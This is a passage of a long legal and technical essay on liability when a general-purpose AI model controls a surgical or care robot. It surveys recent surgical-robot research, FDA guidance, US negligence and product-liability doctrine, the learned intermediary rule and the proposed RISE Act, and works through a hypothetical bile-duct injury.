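# Who should be liable when a general-purpose AI model controls a medical robot

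## The robots, the four parties and the basic rules of liability

Liability law determines who pays when a person's conduct or a company's product injures somebody. With a typical surgical robot, a surgeon moves the controls at a console and the robot repeats the movement on a smaller scale inside the patient. If the operation goes wrong, the legal dispute is a fairly familiar one over the surgeon's skill or a faulty part. Most hospital robots still work this way, but engineers have started to let AI models choose some of the movements, and the newest of these models come from companies whose main business is not medical devices.

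A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. When one controls a surgical or care robot, at least four parties contribute to the robot's movements. A model developer trains the model and supplies it to other companies, a device maker builds it into a robot and sells the finished machine, a hospital buys the robot, and a clinician supervises it. It is still an open question which of them should pay when the robot injures a patient. Courts have had little occasion to settle it, since no public report up to December 2026 appears to describe a general-purpose model moving surgical instruments inside a living patient.

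### How a general-purpose model moves a robot

The usual design is a vision-language-action model. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as taking in camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's current state, and producing physical actions in real time. The standard construction joins a vision-language model, which connects pictures with text, to an action decoder, which turns the result into motor commands. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) reports that the designers of Google's RT-2 wrote arm movements as text tokens, the word fragments that a chatbot produces, so that the model could apply what it had learned from web pages to moving an arm.

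Before vision-language-action models, engineers usually trained a separate policy for each task (a policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next). A vision-language-action model uses one policy for many tasks and switches between them when instructed. This makes it commercially attractive, but it also means that the company that trained the model may know very little about any one use of it.

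Suppose the instruction is to clip the left of two tubes. The model receives the latest images from the camera inside the abdomen and produces a short sequence of arm movements. The robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images. In some systems, the model only writes the next step of a plan in words, and a smaller program controls the arm movements.

The device maker records demonstrations on its own robot and trains the model further on them. It also adds ordinary software that caps speed and force or keeps the instruments out of certain regions, and it gives the clinician a pedal or button that stops the arm. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, but they are crude, since a force cap does not prevent a gentle, precise cut in the wrong place.

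### What the robots have done so far

The best-known demonstration is *SRT-H*, from Johns Hopkins University (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders it had not been trained on, and succeeded on all eight without human intervention. All the tissue was ex vivo, meaning outside a living body.

SRT-H has two levels. The upper level uses its view of the scene to produce a plain-language instruction, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A flag determines which of the two goes to the lower level, which moves the arms. A video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page shows the clip applier moving toward both tubes at once and a corrective instruction bringing it back to one. To train this behaviour, the researchers deliberately put the robot into bad positions and recorded how to get out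 of them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of over 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, from 34 pig gallbladders. A surgical resident trained the two research assistants who recorded them, neither of whom held a clinical post. The recordings split the work into 17 tasks, consisting of grasping the gallbladder, putting three clips on each of two tubes, cutting each tube, and returning to a home position between these steps.

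Eight successes on eight organs are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of around 30%. The robot also did less than some press accounts suggest. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a completed gallbladder removal, but the robot did only the clipping and cutting. For the training data, people had first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. The team also left out roughly 10% of the specimens because their anatomy was abnormal, for instance with the artery crossing the duct, although surgeons have to treat patients with such anatomy too.

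SRT-H's makers trained it for one phase of one operation, so it is not a general-purpose model in the sense used here. A lawsuit over such a system would not involve a separate model developer.

GR00T-H, by contrast, builds on GR00T N1.6, a general robot model from the chip company Nvidia. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained that model further on about 600 hours of surgical recordings, then tuned it on a few hours of data for each robot and task. The recordings came from a pool contributed by more than 50 institutions, including device makers. CMR Surgical alone gave 489 hours of human operations on its Versius robot. The chain of parties is already visible here, although they all worked on one paper.

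On a silicone practice pad, GR00T-H completed a whole suture in 5 of 20 attempts. Nvidia's base model, with the same final tuning but without the surgical layer, completed none. A smaller program that the team had trained only for that task also completed none. The researchers then tested GR00T-H on pork belly, dividing the suture into 29 steps and running ten trials of each, with an average success rate of 64%. Knot-tying never failed, while the two steps of cutting the thread succeeded in 2 and 3 trials out of ten. The team scored each step separately, so the chance of completing a whole suture is far below 64%. If the two cutting steps were independent, only about 6% of attempts would succeed at both. Nelson and his co-authors say that the model cannot detect torn tissue, a failed instrument or a patient who moves, and that its behaviour on live tissue is unknown. They want animal studies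 before anyone considers using it on people.

In one of their comparisons, which used an unfamiliar wound under different lighting, the single-task program averaged 5% across the steps, the base model 30% and GR00T-H 54%. Both the general training and the surgical training seem to have contributed, which suggests that it will often be hard to attribute a bad movement to one layer or the other. The base model also changes quickly. The paper on N1.6 appeared in April 2026, and by September *HumynexSurg-1* (2026), a paper on liposuction recordings, was citing a surgical version that Nvidia had built on N1.7.

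Machines have treated human patients for years without a clinician steering them, but not under the control of general-purpose models. *Surgery 4.0* gives laser eye surgery, robotic milling of bone for joint implants and radiosurgery of brain targets as examples. In each, a clinician approves a plan and the machine carries it out as a fixed sequence. A closer case is Horizon Surgical's eye-surgery robot, which has been through a first trial in people. According to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, AI identifies the tissues in the eye and guides the arm movements. A narrow image-recognition model could do that job, so the trial is not evidence that a general-purpose model has controlled surgery on a person. The humanoid robots in UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* operated on live animals, and one removed a gallbladder, but surgeons steered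 them throughout.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers use a scale borrowed from self-driving cars to describe how much a robot does by itself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels in *Medical robotics*, and *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists a common version. At level 0 the robot has no autonomy. Level 1 is robot assistance, in which the surgeon makes every movement and the robot steadies or scales it. At level 2 the robot can do a specific subtask under supervision. At level 3, which some papers call supervised autonomy and others conditional autonomy, it does an entire task while the surgeon watches and can step in. Level 4 is high autonomy, with little human intervention, and level 5 is surgery without any human involvement.

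Nearly all the robots on the market have low levels of autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at level 1 and 6% at level 3, and these figures probably come from that review.

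Legal rules should not rely much on a robot's autonomy level. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reserves level 4 for systems that carry out complete procedures, yet *Surgery 4.0* gives the same grade to a laser that cuts a flap by a preset plan. More importantly, the level measures how much the human does, not how predictable the machine is. A level-4 bone mill can be more predictable than a level-2 robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, because the mill follows a path that the surgeon has already seen, while the robot works out its path as it goes. An older technical standard, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* also describes, may be more useful to a court. It divides control into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. A court could ask whether the human or the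 machine performed each one.

### Where regulation stands in December 2026

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The first reached the market in the 1990s. The FDA has authorised them through several routes, which require different amounts of evidence.

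In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document whose topics include stability and delay, control of instrument position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. The guidance covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and robots whose operator sits outside the operating room, though the agency says some of its advice may be relevant to them. Medmarc, an insurer of device companies, believes this is the first formal guidance on surgical robots from the FDA's device centre (*FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). The draft is not final, and RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in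 robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity demands and for answers on animal testing and simulation.

For the robots that the draft omits, the FDA held a public workshop on 2 and 3 December. The notice, FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience so that the agency could better weigh benefits and risks. Medmarc adds that terminology was on the agenda, which gives an idea of how early the discussion is. Surgical robots and AI are both among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. (Anyone searching for these documents should know that a September 2026 executive order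 has federal agencies writing "super intelligence" or "SI" for "artificial intelligence", and that FDA pages currently use both.)

Another government agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to seven teams working on autonomous medical robots. Four are building robots that travel through blood vessels to remove the clots that cause strokes, one is building a simulator to test those robots, and two are making microrobots. The teams must show autonomous functions on a bench or biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or cadavers after 60 months. The agency's descriptions mention reinforcement learning and imitation learning, which are ways to train a system for a particular job, but not general-purpose models.

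### Negligence, defects and shared debts

In practice, people still treat the surgeon as responsible. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by a mostly London-based group of clinicians and engineers, says that the surgeon, or at times the anaesthetist, remains ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. It also raises the concern that decisions by an AI model will blur who is in charge. According to Nordqvist, a 2026 white paper from SAGES, an American society of surgeons, names clinicians, health systems and AI developers as parties who could be responsible. "AI developers" covers two different companies when one trains the model and another builds the robot. The model developer knows how it trained the model and what the latest update changed, while the device maker knows the instruments, the surgical data and the limits around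 the model.

American injury law is mostly state law, and it gives an injured patient two main ways to claim compensation. One is negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury and the loss. The standard of proof is "more likely than not". Reasonable care for a surgeon is roughly what a competent colleague would have done, while for a company it may mean the tests that a sensible company would have run before selling the product or sending out an update.

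Under strict product liability, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, however careful it was. (The European Union's new product liability rules also require no proof of fault.) The patient still has to prove a defect, and American law recognises three kinds.

A manufacturing defect exists when one unit departs from its design, such as a robot with a badly fitted force sensor or a model file corrupted during installation. A design defect affects every unit. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost, and some ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. A warning defect exists when inadequate instructions or warnings left a foreseeable risk higher than it needed to be.

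A trained model fits these categories a little awkwardly. If every robot runs the same model and one of them makes a bad cut, that robot has probably not departed from its design, so the claim will usually be about design or warnings. No engineer chose the movement that caused the harm, so the patient's lawyers need to identify something that people did choose, such as the training data or the lack of a compulsory stop before each cut, and show that a better choice was available. That argument is much like a negligence claim, so strict liability is less strict in practice than its name suggests.

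More than one party can be liable for the same injury. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the parties then settle shares among themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is $2 million and a jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the device maker, 20% each to the model developer and the hospital, and 10% to the surgeon. The patient can collect all $2 million from the hospital, which then claims $1 million from the device maker, $400,000 from the model developer and $200,000 from the surgeon. If the device maker is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay, the hospital must cover that $1 million or share it with the other parties. Under a rule that each party owes only its own share, the patient would lose the $1 million instead. Many states have moved partway toward this second rule, for example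 by keeping joint liability only for financial losses or only for parties with a large share of the fault.

### The gallbladder case

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. Bile runs from the liver to the gut through the common bile duct, and the gallbladder connects to that duct through a short side branch, the cystic duct. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and a nearby artery and leaves the common bile duct intact. An American hospital owns a robot that does the clipping and cutting at level 3 and has FDA authorisation for supervised use. The surgeon approves a target on the screen, watches, and can stop the arm with a pedal. In one patient, the two ducts run side by side for a couple of centimetres before they join, and the robot cuts the common bile duct. The patient needs reconstructive surgery, misses a year of work and has lasting liver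 problems. Nobody disputes that the loss is $2 million, and all four parties can pay.

Nine days before the operation, the robot had received a new version of its general-purpose model, which the model developer had released to make robots faster. The developer's staff tested the new version on warehouse and kitchen tasks, where it made fewer errors. They also saw that it paused less often when two similar objects lay close together, which the release notes listed as "fewer unnecessary pauses". The developer knew that the device maker used the model for surgery but ran no surgical tests. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA noted in an August 2026 paper that the model developer, rather than the device manufacturer, may initiate changes to the model.

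The device maker trained the new version on its own surgical recordings, as it had the old one, and then replayed 400 past operations through both. The new version did better overall. Only eleven of the patients had ducts that ran side by side. Among those eleven, the old version picked the wrong target in one and the new version in two, and the engineers attributed the difference to chance. They had read the release notes. They also relied on the model's pauses as an informal safeguard and had never built a compulsory stop before each cut, which would have cost about $200,000 in engineering time and added a minute to each operation. In their notice to hospitals, they reported improved performance but didn't mention the pauses.

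The hospital's equipment office filed the notice without passing it on to the surgeons. Five days after the update, another surgeon stopped the robot as it moved to clip the wrong duct, and reported this through the hospital's incident system. By the day of the injury, nobody had read the report, and the device maker had not heard of it.

The surgeon in charge had supervised the robot in sixty operations without trouble and did not know about the update or the near miss. The device maker's training course had taught that the robot pauses when the view of the ducts is ambiguous. During this operation, the surgeon looked at the camera view for a few seconds, took the lack of a pause as a good sign, and approved the target. The surgeon did not order an X-ray of the ducts with dye, which would probably have shown the mistake. The scissors closed about three seconds after they settled on the duct,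 and the surgeon pressed the pedal after the cut.

The robot saved the video, the arm positions and the model's version number. The model developer still has the old version on its servers, so with the device maker's help it could run the recording through both versions and see whether the old one would have paused. Neither company has done this yet.

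## The view that the supervising clinician should answer

The simplest answer to the gallbladder case is that the surgeon should pay. Of the four parties, only the surgeon had met the patient. The surgeon chose to operate with the robot, explained the risks, obtained consent, looked at the ducts on the screen, approved the target and could have stopped the arm with a pedal. The model developer and the device maker had to work with averages over many patients, and averages hide the unusual anatomy that surgeons train for years to notice.

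This view also has practical advantages. Courts have long experience of judging surgeons and could rely on ordinary evidence here. Another surgeon could watch the video and tell the jury whether a competent colleague would have approved that target, so nobody would have to explain the model. Surgeons already carry insurance against such claims. A surgeon who cannot blame the robot also has a strong reason to keep watching it, whereas people who share responsibility may rely on each other to do so.

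In 1949 Pennsylvania's highest court compared a surgeon, who answers for the whole operating room, to the captain of a ship. It held that a jury could find a doctor liable for the carelessness of a hospital intern who was assisting, because the doctor had complete control of the room. A supporter of the clinician view could argue that a stop pedal gives a clinician the same control over a robot. Most courts have since narrowed the rule, largely because hospitals became liable for their own staff.

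Under negligence law, a careless surgeon is liable, but the companies can be liable too. Making the clinician solely liable would require a further rule that protects the other parties. An existing doctrine provides some of that protection in claims about warnings, and a bill in the US Senate would go much further.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

Manufacturers ordinarily have to warn the people who use their products. But patients get prescription drugs and robotic surgery only through a clinician, and many would struggle to understand a technical warning. The learned intermediary doctrine therefore lets a maker of drugs or medical devices meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their clinician. The clinician uses the warning and knowledge of the patient to decide what to do and what to tell the patient. If the clinician ignores an adequate warning, the patient's claim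 is against the clinician.

The name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals court decision. Chloroquine, which Sterling sold as Aralen, had damaged a patient's eyesight. Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that affected only a few unusually sensitive people. The court disagreed, describing the doctor as a "learned intermediary" between company and patient. It reasoned that a doctor who knew about the side effect and its symptoms would have had a good chance of preventing the injury. The court used the phrase in explaining why Sterling was liable, though companies now use it in their defence.

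Many later courts have relied on *Reyes v. Wyeth*, a 1974 decision by another federal appeals court. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), a law firm's note on AI and the doctrine, takes three premises from it: doctors know enough to weigh a drug's risks and benefits, they deal with the patient directly, and they are in the best position to give advice that fits the patient. Alabama's Supreme Court quoted *Reyes* in 1984 for the rule that the maker's duty is "limited to an obligation to advise the prescribing physician of any potential dangers", in a passage that Bradley's *Alabama Chapter of DRI's Product Liability Defenses* (2019) reproduces.

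But Wyeth lost too, under an exception that may matter more for surgical robots than the usual rule. A nurse at a public clinic had given a baby Wyeth's oral polio vaccine without any doctor considering whether that child should have it, and the baby developed polio. Because nobody had made an individual judgment, the court held that the company could not rely on the rule and should have made sure a warning reached the parents.

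The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law many courts follow, covered both situations in section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The maker of a prescription drug or device must give reasonable warnings and instructions to clinicians who can reduce the risk by following them. If the maker knows, or has reason to know, that clinicians will not be able to do so, it must warn the patient. Warning the patient makes sense for a vaccine but is little use during an operation. Even so, under the section, a warning to the surgeon is enough only if the surgeon can act on it.

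A few courts have departed further from the doctrine. In 1999 New Jersey's Supreme Court declined to apply it where a company had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to consumers. West Virginia's highest court rejected it in 2007, partly because of such advertising, but the legislature restored it in 2016. Most states still apply it, to devices as well as drugs. *Judge: Learned Intermediary Doctrine Bars Claims Against IVC Distributor* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Alabama extended the doctrine to a company that marketed and distributed a filter for a large vein. The judge ruled that the company had no duty to tell the patient that the filter was unsuitable for long-term use, but dismissed only part of the case.

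An adequate warning can require considerable detail. In *Blackburn v. Shire* (2022), a patient blamed a bowel drug for kidney damage. The label advised doctors to test the kidneys before treatment and "periodically" during it. The patient argued that it should have been more specific, and Shire replied that the learned intermediary doctrine left such decisions to the doctor. Alabama's Supreme Court dismissed Shire's argument as a "red herring", according to Legal Newsline's *Drug company must tell doctors how to prescribe, Alabama court rules*, and held that a warning claim can cover instructions for reducing a risk. It also held that the patient could win by showing that a better label would have changed the doctor's testing, even if the doctor would still have prescribed the drug.

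Boranian (2022), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device companies, agreed with the dissenting judge that the ruling dangerously intruded on the doctor-patient relationship. On this view, manufacturers have no duty to tell doctors how to practise medicine. This argument is easier to accept for a pill than for a robot, because a robot's maker has to train surgeons to use it anyway.

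The learned intermediary doctrine applies only to claims of failure to warn. A patient can concede that the surgeon received a perfect warning and still argue that the robot's design was defective because it lacked a compulsory stop before each cut. The doctrine does not by itself defeat that claim. Section 6(c) of the Restatement would make such claims very hard to win, because it treats a prescription device as defectively designed only if no reasonable, well-informed clinician would prescribe it for any class of patients. Courts have mostly been reluctant to adopt that test. The doctrine also removes one claim against the maker without making the surgeon liable, so a patient whose surgeon took reasonable care may be left with no claim against anybody.

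### The RISE Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (S. 2081), would make AI developers immune from most civil claims, including design claims, when a professional uses their product to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on 12 June 2025. Her office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the current mix of state rules discourages investment in AI for professionals, and that licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make".

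The bill defines a developer as anyone who trains, modifies or substantially contributes to an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under their own brand. Both the model developer and the device maker would qualify, and a hospital that retrained the model on its own recordings might too. The bill defines a learned professional as a licensed individual who has specialised training and a duty of care to clients, and who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". A surgeon would normally qualify, but a patient could argue that a surgeon with a few seconds to react is not exercising independent judgment, and that the immunity therefore does not apply.

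The drafters seem to have had chatbots in mind. They did not define "artificial intelligence product", so it is unclear whether the product is the model or the whole robot. The immunity covers "errors", and the first half of that definition concerns outputs, actions and omissions that are false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete. Those words poorly describe a surgical mistake such as cutting the wrong duct. The second half fits better, since it covers a product's failure to do what it expressly or implicitly claims it can do.

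To qualify for the immunity, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. One is a model card, which describes the training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards. The other is the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate its outputs during training. The developer may withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

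These duties would give surgeons and patients' lawyers information that companies now often withhold. But the bill does not require any agency to check the documents, and its standard for model cards depends partly on what "industry peers" publish. A model card with little detail might therefore meet the standard if every company published one like it.

The immunity covers ordinary negligence but not recklessness or wilful misconduct, so a developer that carelessly skipped a cheap test could still be immune. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. Missing the deadline removes the immunity only if the missing update causes a harm that occurs after the deadline.

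Where the immunity applies, it overrides claims under state law, except those involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside a professional's use of the product. The bill would therefore probably not cover a care robot that a family runs at home without a clinician, and the robot's developers could still face ordinary claims.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. It was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025 but does not appear to have become law. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

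### The Alabama heart-screening case

An Alabama wrongful-death case seems to support the view that the clinician should answer. According to Bettelheim's Axios article *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026), the software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The opinion itself, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), is less favourable to developers than the article's account.

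Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015, some months after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme of up to 31 tests, licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with him and, according to his mother, essentially told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later from a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

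His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors, and the trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. In May 2023 Alabama's Supreme Court upheld that judgment on the negligence allegations against HeartWise. The court relied on the licence, which left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", to work out which tasks HeartWise had taken on. These included entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in the software.

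In her complaint, however, the widow accused HeartWise of misreading scans and failing to diagnose the disease, which were the doctors' responsibilities. She did not allege wrong data or inaccurate protocols. Her lawyers later argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but this claim was not in the complaint, and her experts had not testified to it. Her cardiology expert said he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise, for putting a 29-year-old man through a programme built for people in their fifties.

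The court also revived the fraud claim against HeartWise over its website advertising, and the negligence claim against the clinic and doctors, who had never asked the trial court to dismiss it. HeartWise could therefore still face a trial, and the court had not decided whether the doctors were careless.

The case differs from one about a surgical robot because HeartWise's software produced a report that a doctor could read at leisure, whereas a robot's output is a movement. The way the court divided the work would still help the gallbladder patient. If a screening company is responsible for accurate protocols, a court would not have to go much further to hold the companies behind a robot responsible for how it selects a duct. But the patient's lawyers would have to allege a design defect from the start and find an expert to support the claim.

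### Whether the surgeon can still exercise judgment

The clinician view works best when the machine proposes something and the clinician has time to think about it. In the gallbladder case, the robot found the target and made the cut, while the surgeon approved the target and monitored the result. The surgeon gave approval in a few seconds but could have taken longer. Monitoring was much harder, since the surgeon had about three seconds to see the mistake, decide to intervene and press the pedal. Research on human supervision gives little reason to expect people to do this reliably.

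The premises of *Reyes* fit the approval fairly well and the monitoring badly. But even to approve, the surgeon has to judge both whether this is the right duct and how far to trust the robot's choice. The first judgment is a matter of surgical training, but the second depends on facts about the model, such as the drop in pauses, that the surgeon can only learn from somebody else.

Defence lawyers have a reply to this. Bexis, another contributor to the blog that Boranian writes for, considered in 2017 what would happen to the doctrine if a fully autonomous robot replaced the surgeon. The proposed answer was that the intermediary would be whichever doctor has the legal duty to discuss consent with the patient. The more complex the technology, the more patients need somebody to explain its risks and the alternatives, so autonomous surgery would make the doctrine more necessary. (In the 2017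 case *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, over a robot that the surgeon controlled, nobody disputed that the doctrine could apply.)

This is a good argument about who should receive warnings before an operation, but it does not show that the doctor who passes them on should pay if the robot cuts the wrong duct. A doctor can tell a patient that the robot picks the wrong duct in a certain share of unusual cases, and the patient can then ask for conventional surgery. But a patient who accepts that risk has not agreed to carelessness, and the doctor who gave the warning may not be in the room during the operation. Bexis also concedes that if hospitals someday leave routine operations to robots and technicians, surgery will begin to look more like using a product than receiving a medical service.

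Winston & Strawn, writing about software that helps choose drugs, suggest that the reasoning behind the learned intermediary doctrine could extend to doctors who use AI, and potentially to an AI system acting alone. If that system controlled a surgical robot, the learned intermediary would be part of the product, and the maker would in effect be warning its own machine.

The law professor Frank Pasquale thinks liability should depend on whether a machine assists a professional or replaces one. In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, he imagines a surgical robot whose maker advertises a feature for avoiding tendons. The sensors fail, no alarm sounds and the surgeon cuts a tendon. Pasquale objects to broad readings of the learned intermediary doctrine that would hold the doctor solely responsible in such a case. When technology only assists, he would let the patient sue both doctor and vendor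 for negligence, even if the doctor often bore most of the responsibility. He thinks strict liability is more appropriate for the vendor if the technology replaces the professional entirely.

He illustrates the difference with software for ordering prescriptions. A program that warns a doctor that two drugs may interact is an assistant, but one that prevents the doctor from prescribing them together has taken over the decision. If the patient needed both drugs, he would hold the vendor and developer strictly liable. He also rejects the argument that surgeons who keep getting sued will press vendors to improve their products, because he thinks a few firms dominate the field and individual surgeons have little power over them.

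Pasquale's distinction is hard to apply to a robot at level 3, which carries out a task while a surgeon watches. The gallbladder robot has a pedal, so it is only an assistant under the test from the prescription example, but during the three seconds before the cut it was closer to a replacement. A court could classify each step separately, treating the robot as an assistant at the approval and a replacement once the scissors began to move. That would fit the facts better, but it would give lawyers another issue to dispute in every case.

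### What the doctors' association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has proposed nearly the opposite of the RISE Act. In November 2026, Bettelheim reports, it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' performance data and limitations. The AMA wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular AI product to be responsible for that product's harmful errors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that a framework from late October had already divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticised the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

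The AMA's strongest argument concerns errors that a physician cannot detect. For instance, an AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician might be unable to check what data it was based on. If an employer requires the tool, the physician also cannot avoid the risk by declining to use it. Making the physician pay damages in such cases would do little to prevent future injuries.

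The proposal is in some tension with the AMA's position on authority. Earlier in 2026 the association adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and remain under physicians' oversight. It is hard to insist that physicians make the final decision and also ask that they be protected from its consequences. The two positions are compatible if physicians remain liable for their own judgments and escape liability only for faults they could not reasonably have noticed. The "used as intended" test would protect them more broadly than that, because a surgeon can use a robot exactly as its maker intended and still approve the wrong duct after a careless look.

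### The surgeon's share in the gallbladder case

Under present law, a jury could well find the surgeon negligent. Surgeons disagree about whether to X-ray the ducts in every patient or only when the anatomy is unclear, so the missing X-ray would not prove negligence by itself. But this patient's ducts ran side by side, and a competent colleague would probably have looked longer than a few seconds or ordered the X-ray. The surgeon's best defence is what the device maker taught about the pauses, since nothing in sixty operations had given reason to doubt it.

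The learned intermediary doctrine would not help the device maker much, because the company's notice left out the pauses and so did not adequately warn anybody. The company could argue that the omission made no difference, since the hospital filed the notice and the surgeon would not have seen a better one. Courts often accept this argument when a doctor never read the warning. The patient could answer that a company that has taught surgeons to rely on a safeguard should correct that teaching in a way that reaches them, such as a message on the robot's screen. In a state that follows *Blackburn*, it would be enough for the patient to show that a proper warning would have led the surgeon to order the X-ray, even if the surgeon would still have used the robot.

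The RISE Act would change the result far more. Suppose it were in force and both companies had published their documents for the old version. The device maker sent out the update nine days before the injury, so it was well within its 30-day grace period. The model developer's grace period would have started earlier, when it released the new version, and might have run out. The patient could argue that neither company had documented the "known limitations" in the first place, and the companies would cite the grace period. The patient could also allege recklessness, but treating two errors in eleven as chance looks more like ordinary carelessness.

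If both companies kept their immunity, the surgeon and the hospital would be the only parties left to sue. In the earlier illustration, the jury assigned them only 30% of the responsibility combined. Under joint and several liability, they would have to cover the whole $2 million, though many American doctors' insurance policies stop at $1 million per claim. In a state where each party owes only its own share and juries may assign fault to immune companies, the patient would collect $600,000. If lawmakers also adopted the AMA's shield and it covered this surgeon, the patient could collect only from the hospital.

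## The view that the hospital should answer

The case for making the hospital liable rests mainly on what it controls, although a hospital can also usually pay more than a surgeon can. The hospital chooses the robot and decides how much training a surgeon needs before using it, who else is in the room, how many operations to schedule each day and when engineers service the arms. It also runs the system in which staff report near misses. In the gallbladder case, a colleague of the surgeon had stopped the robot four days earlier and reported it to the hospital, but the surgeon had no way of knowing this.

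The hospital also sees more patients than any one surgeon does. In the device maker's replay of 400 operations, the old version of the model picked the wrong target once, when the ducts ran side by side. At that rate, a surgeon who does sixty operations has about an 86% chance of never encountering the mistake. A hospital with ten such surgeons has about a 78% chance of encountering it at least once, and it can then warn the other nine or take the robot out of use the same day. The AMA's proposal that hospitals answer for AI products whose use they require draws on the same idea of control.

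### Careless employees and careless hospitals

American malpractice law still puts most of the liability on physicians, and hospitals may share it depending on the facts, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). A hospital can be liable for its employees' carelessness or for its own.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for injuries an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) applies this to hospitals, which could also be sued when a physician they employ carelessly uses a flawed AI recommendation. But many American surgeons are not hospital employees. They run their own practices and operate at the hospital with its permission. Courts have partly closed this gap by holding hospitals liable for doctors who appear to patients to be hospital staff.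 This applies more readily to an anaesthetist the hospital supplied than to a surgeon the patient chose.

Vicarious liability also requires a careless person. A hospital pays if its nurse miscounts the sponges and leaves one inside a patient, but if a machine miscounts them, the patient has to find a person who was careless or prove that the machine was defective. A supporter of the hospital view could fairly call this a loophole, since a hospital could reduce its liability by replacing staff with robots.

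The leading case on a hospital's own carelessness began when Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game in Illinois in 1960. The doctor on emergency call put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, darkened and went cold. Over the next three days the doctor notched the cast, cut it back and finally split it with a saw, which also cut the leg. Two weeks after the accident Darling moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons tried to save the leg but had to amputate it below the knee.

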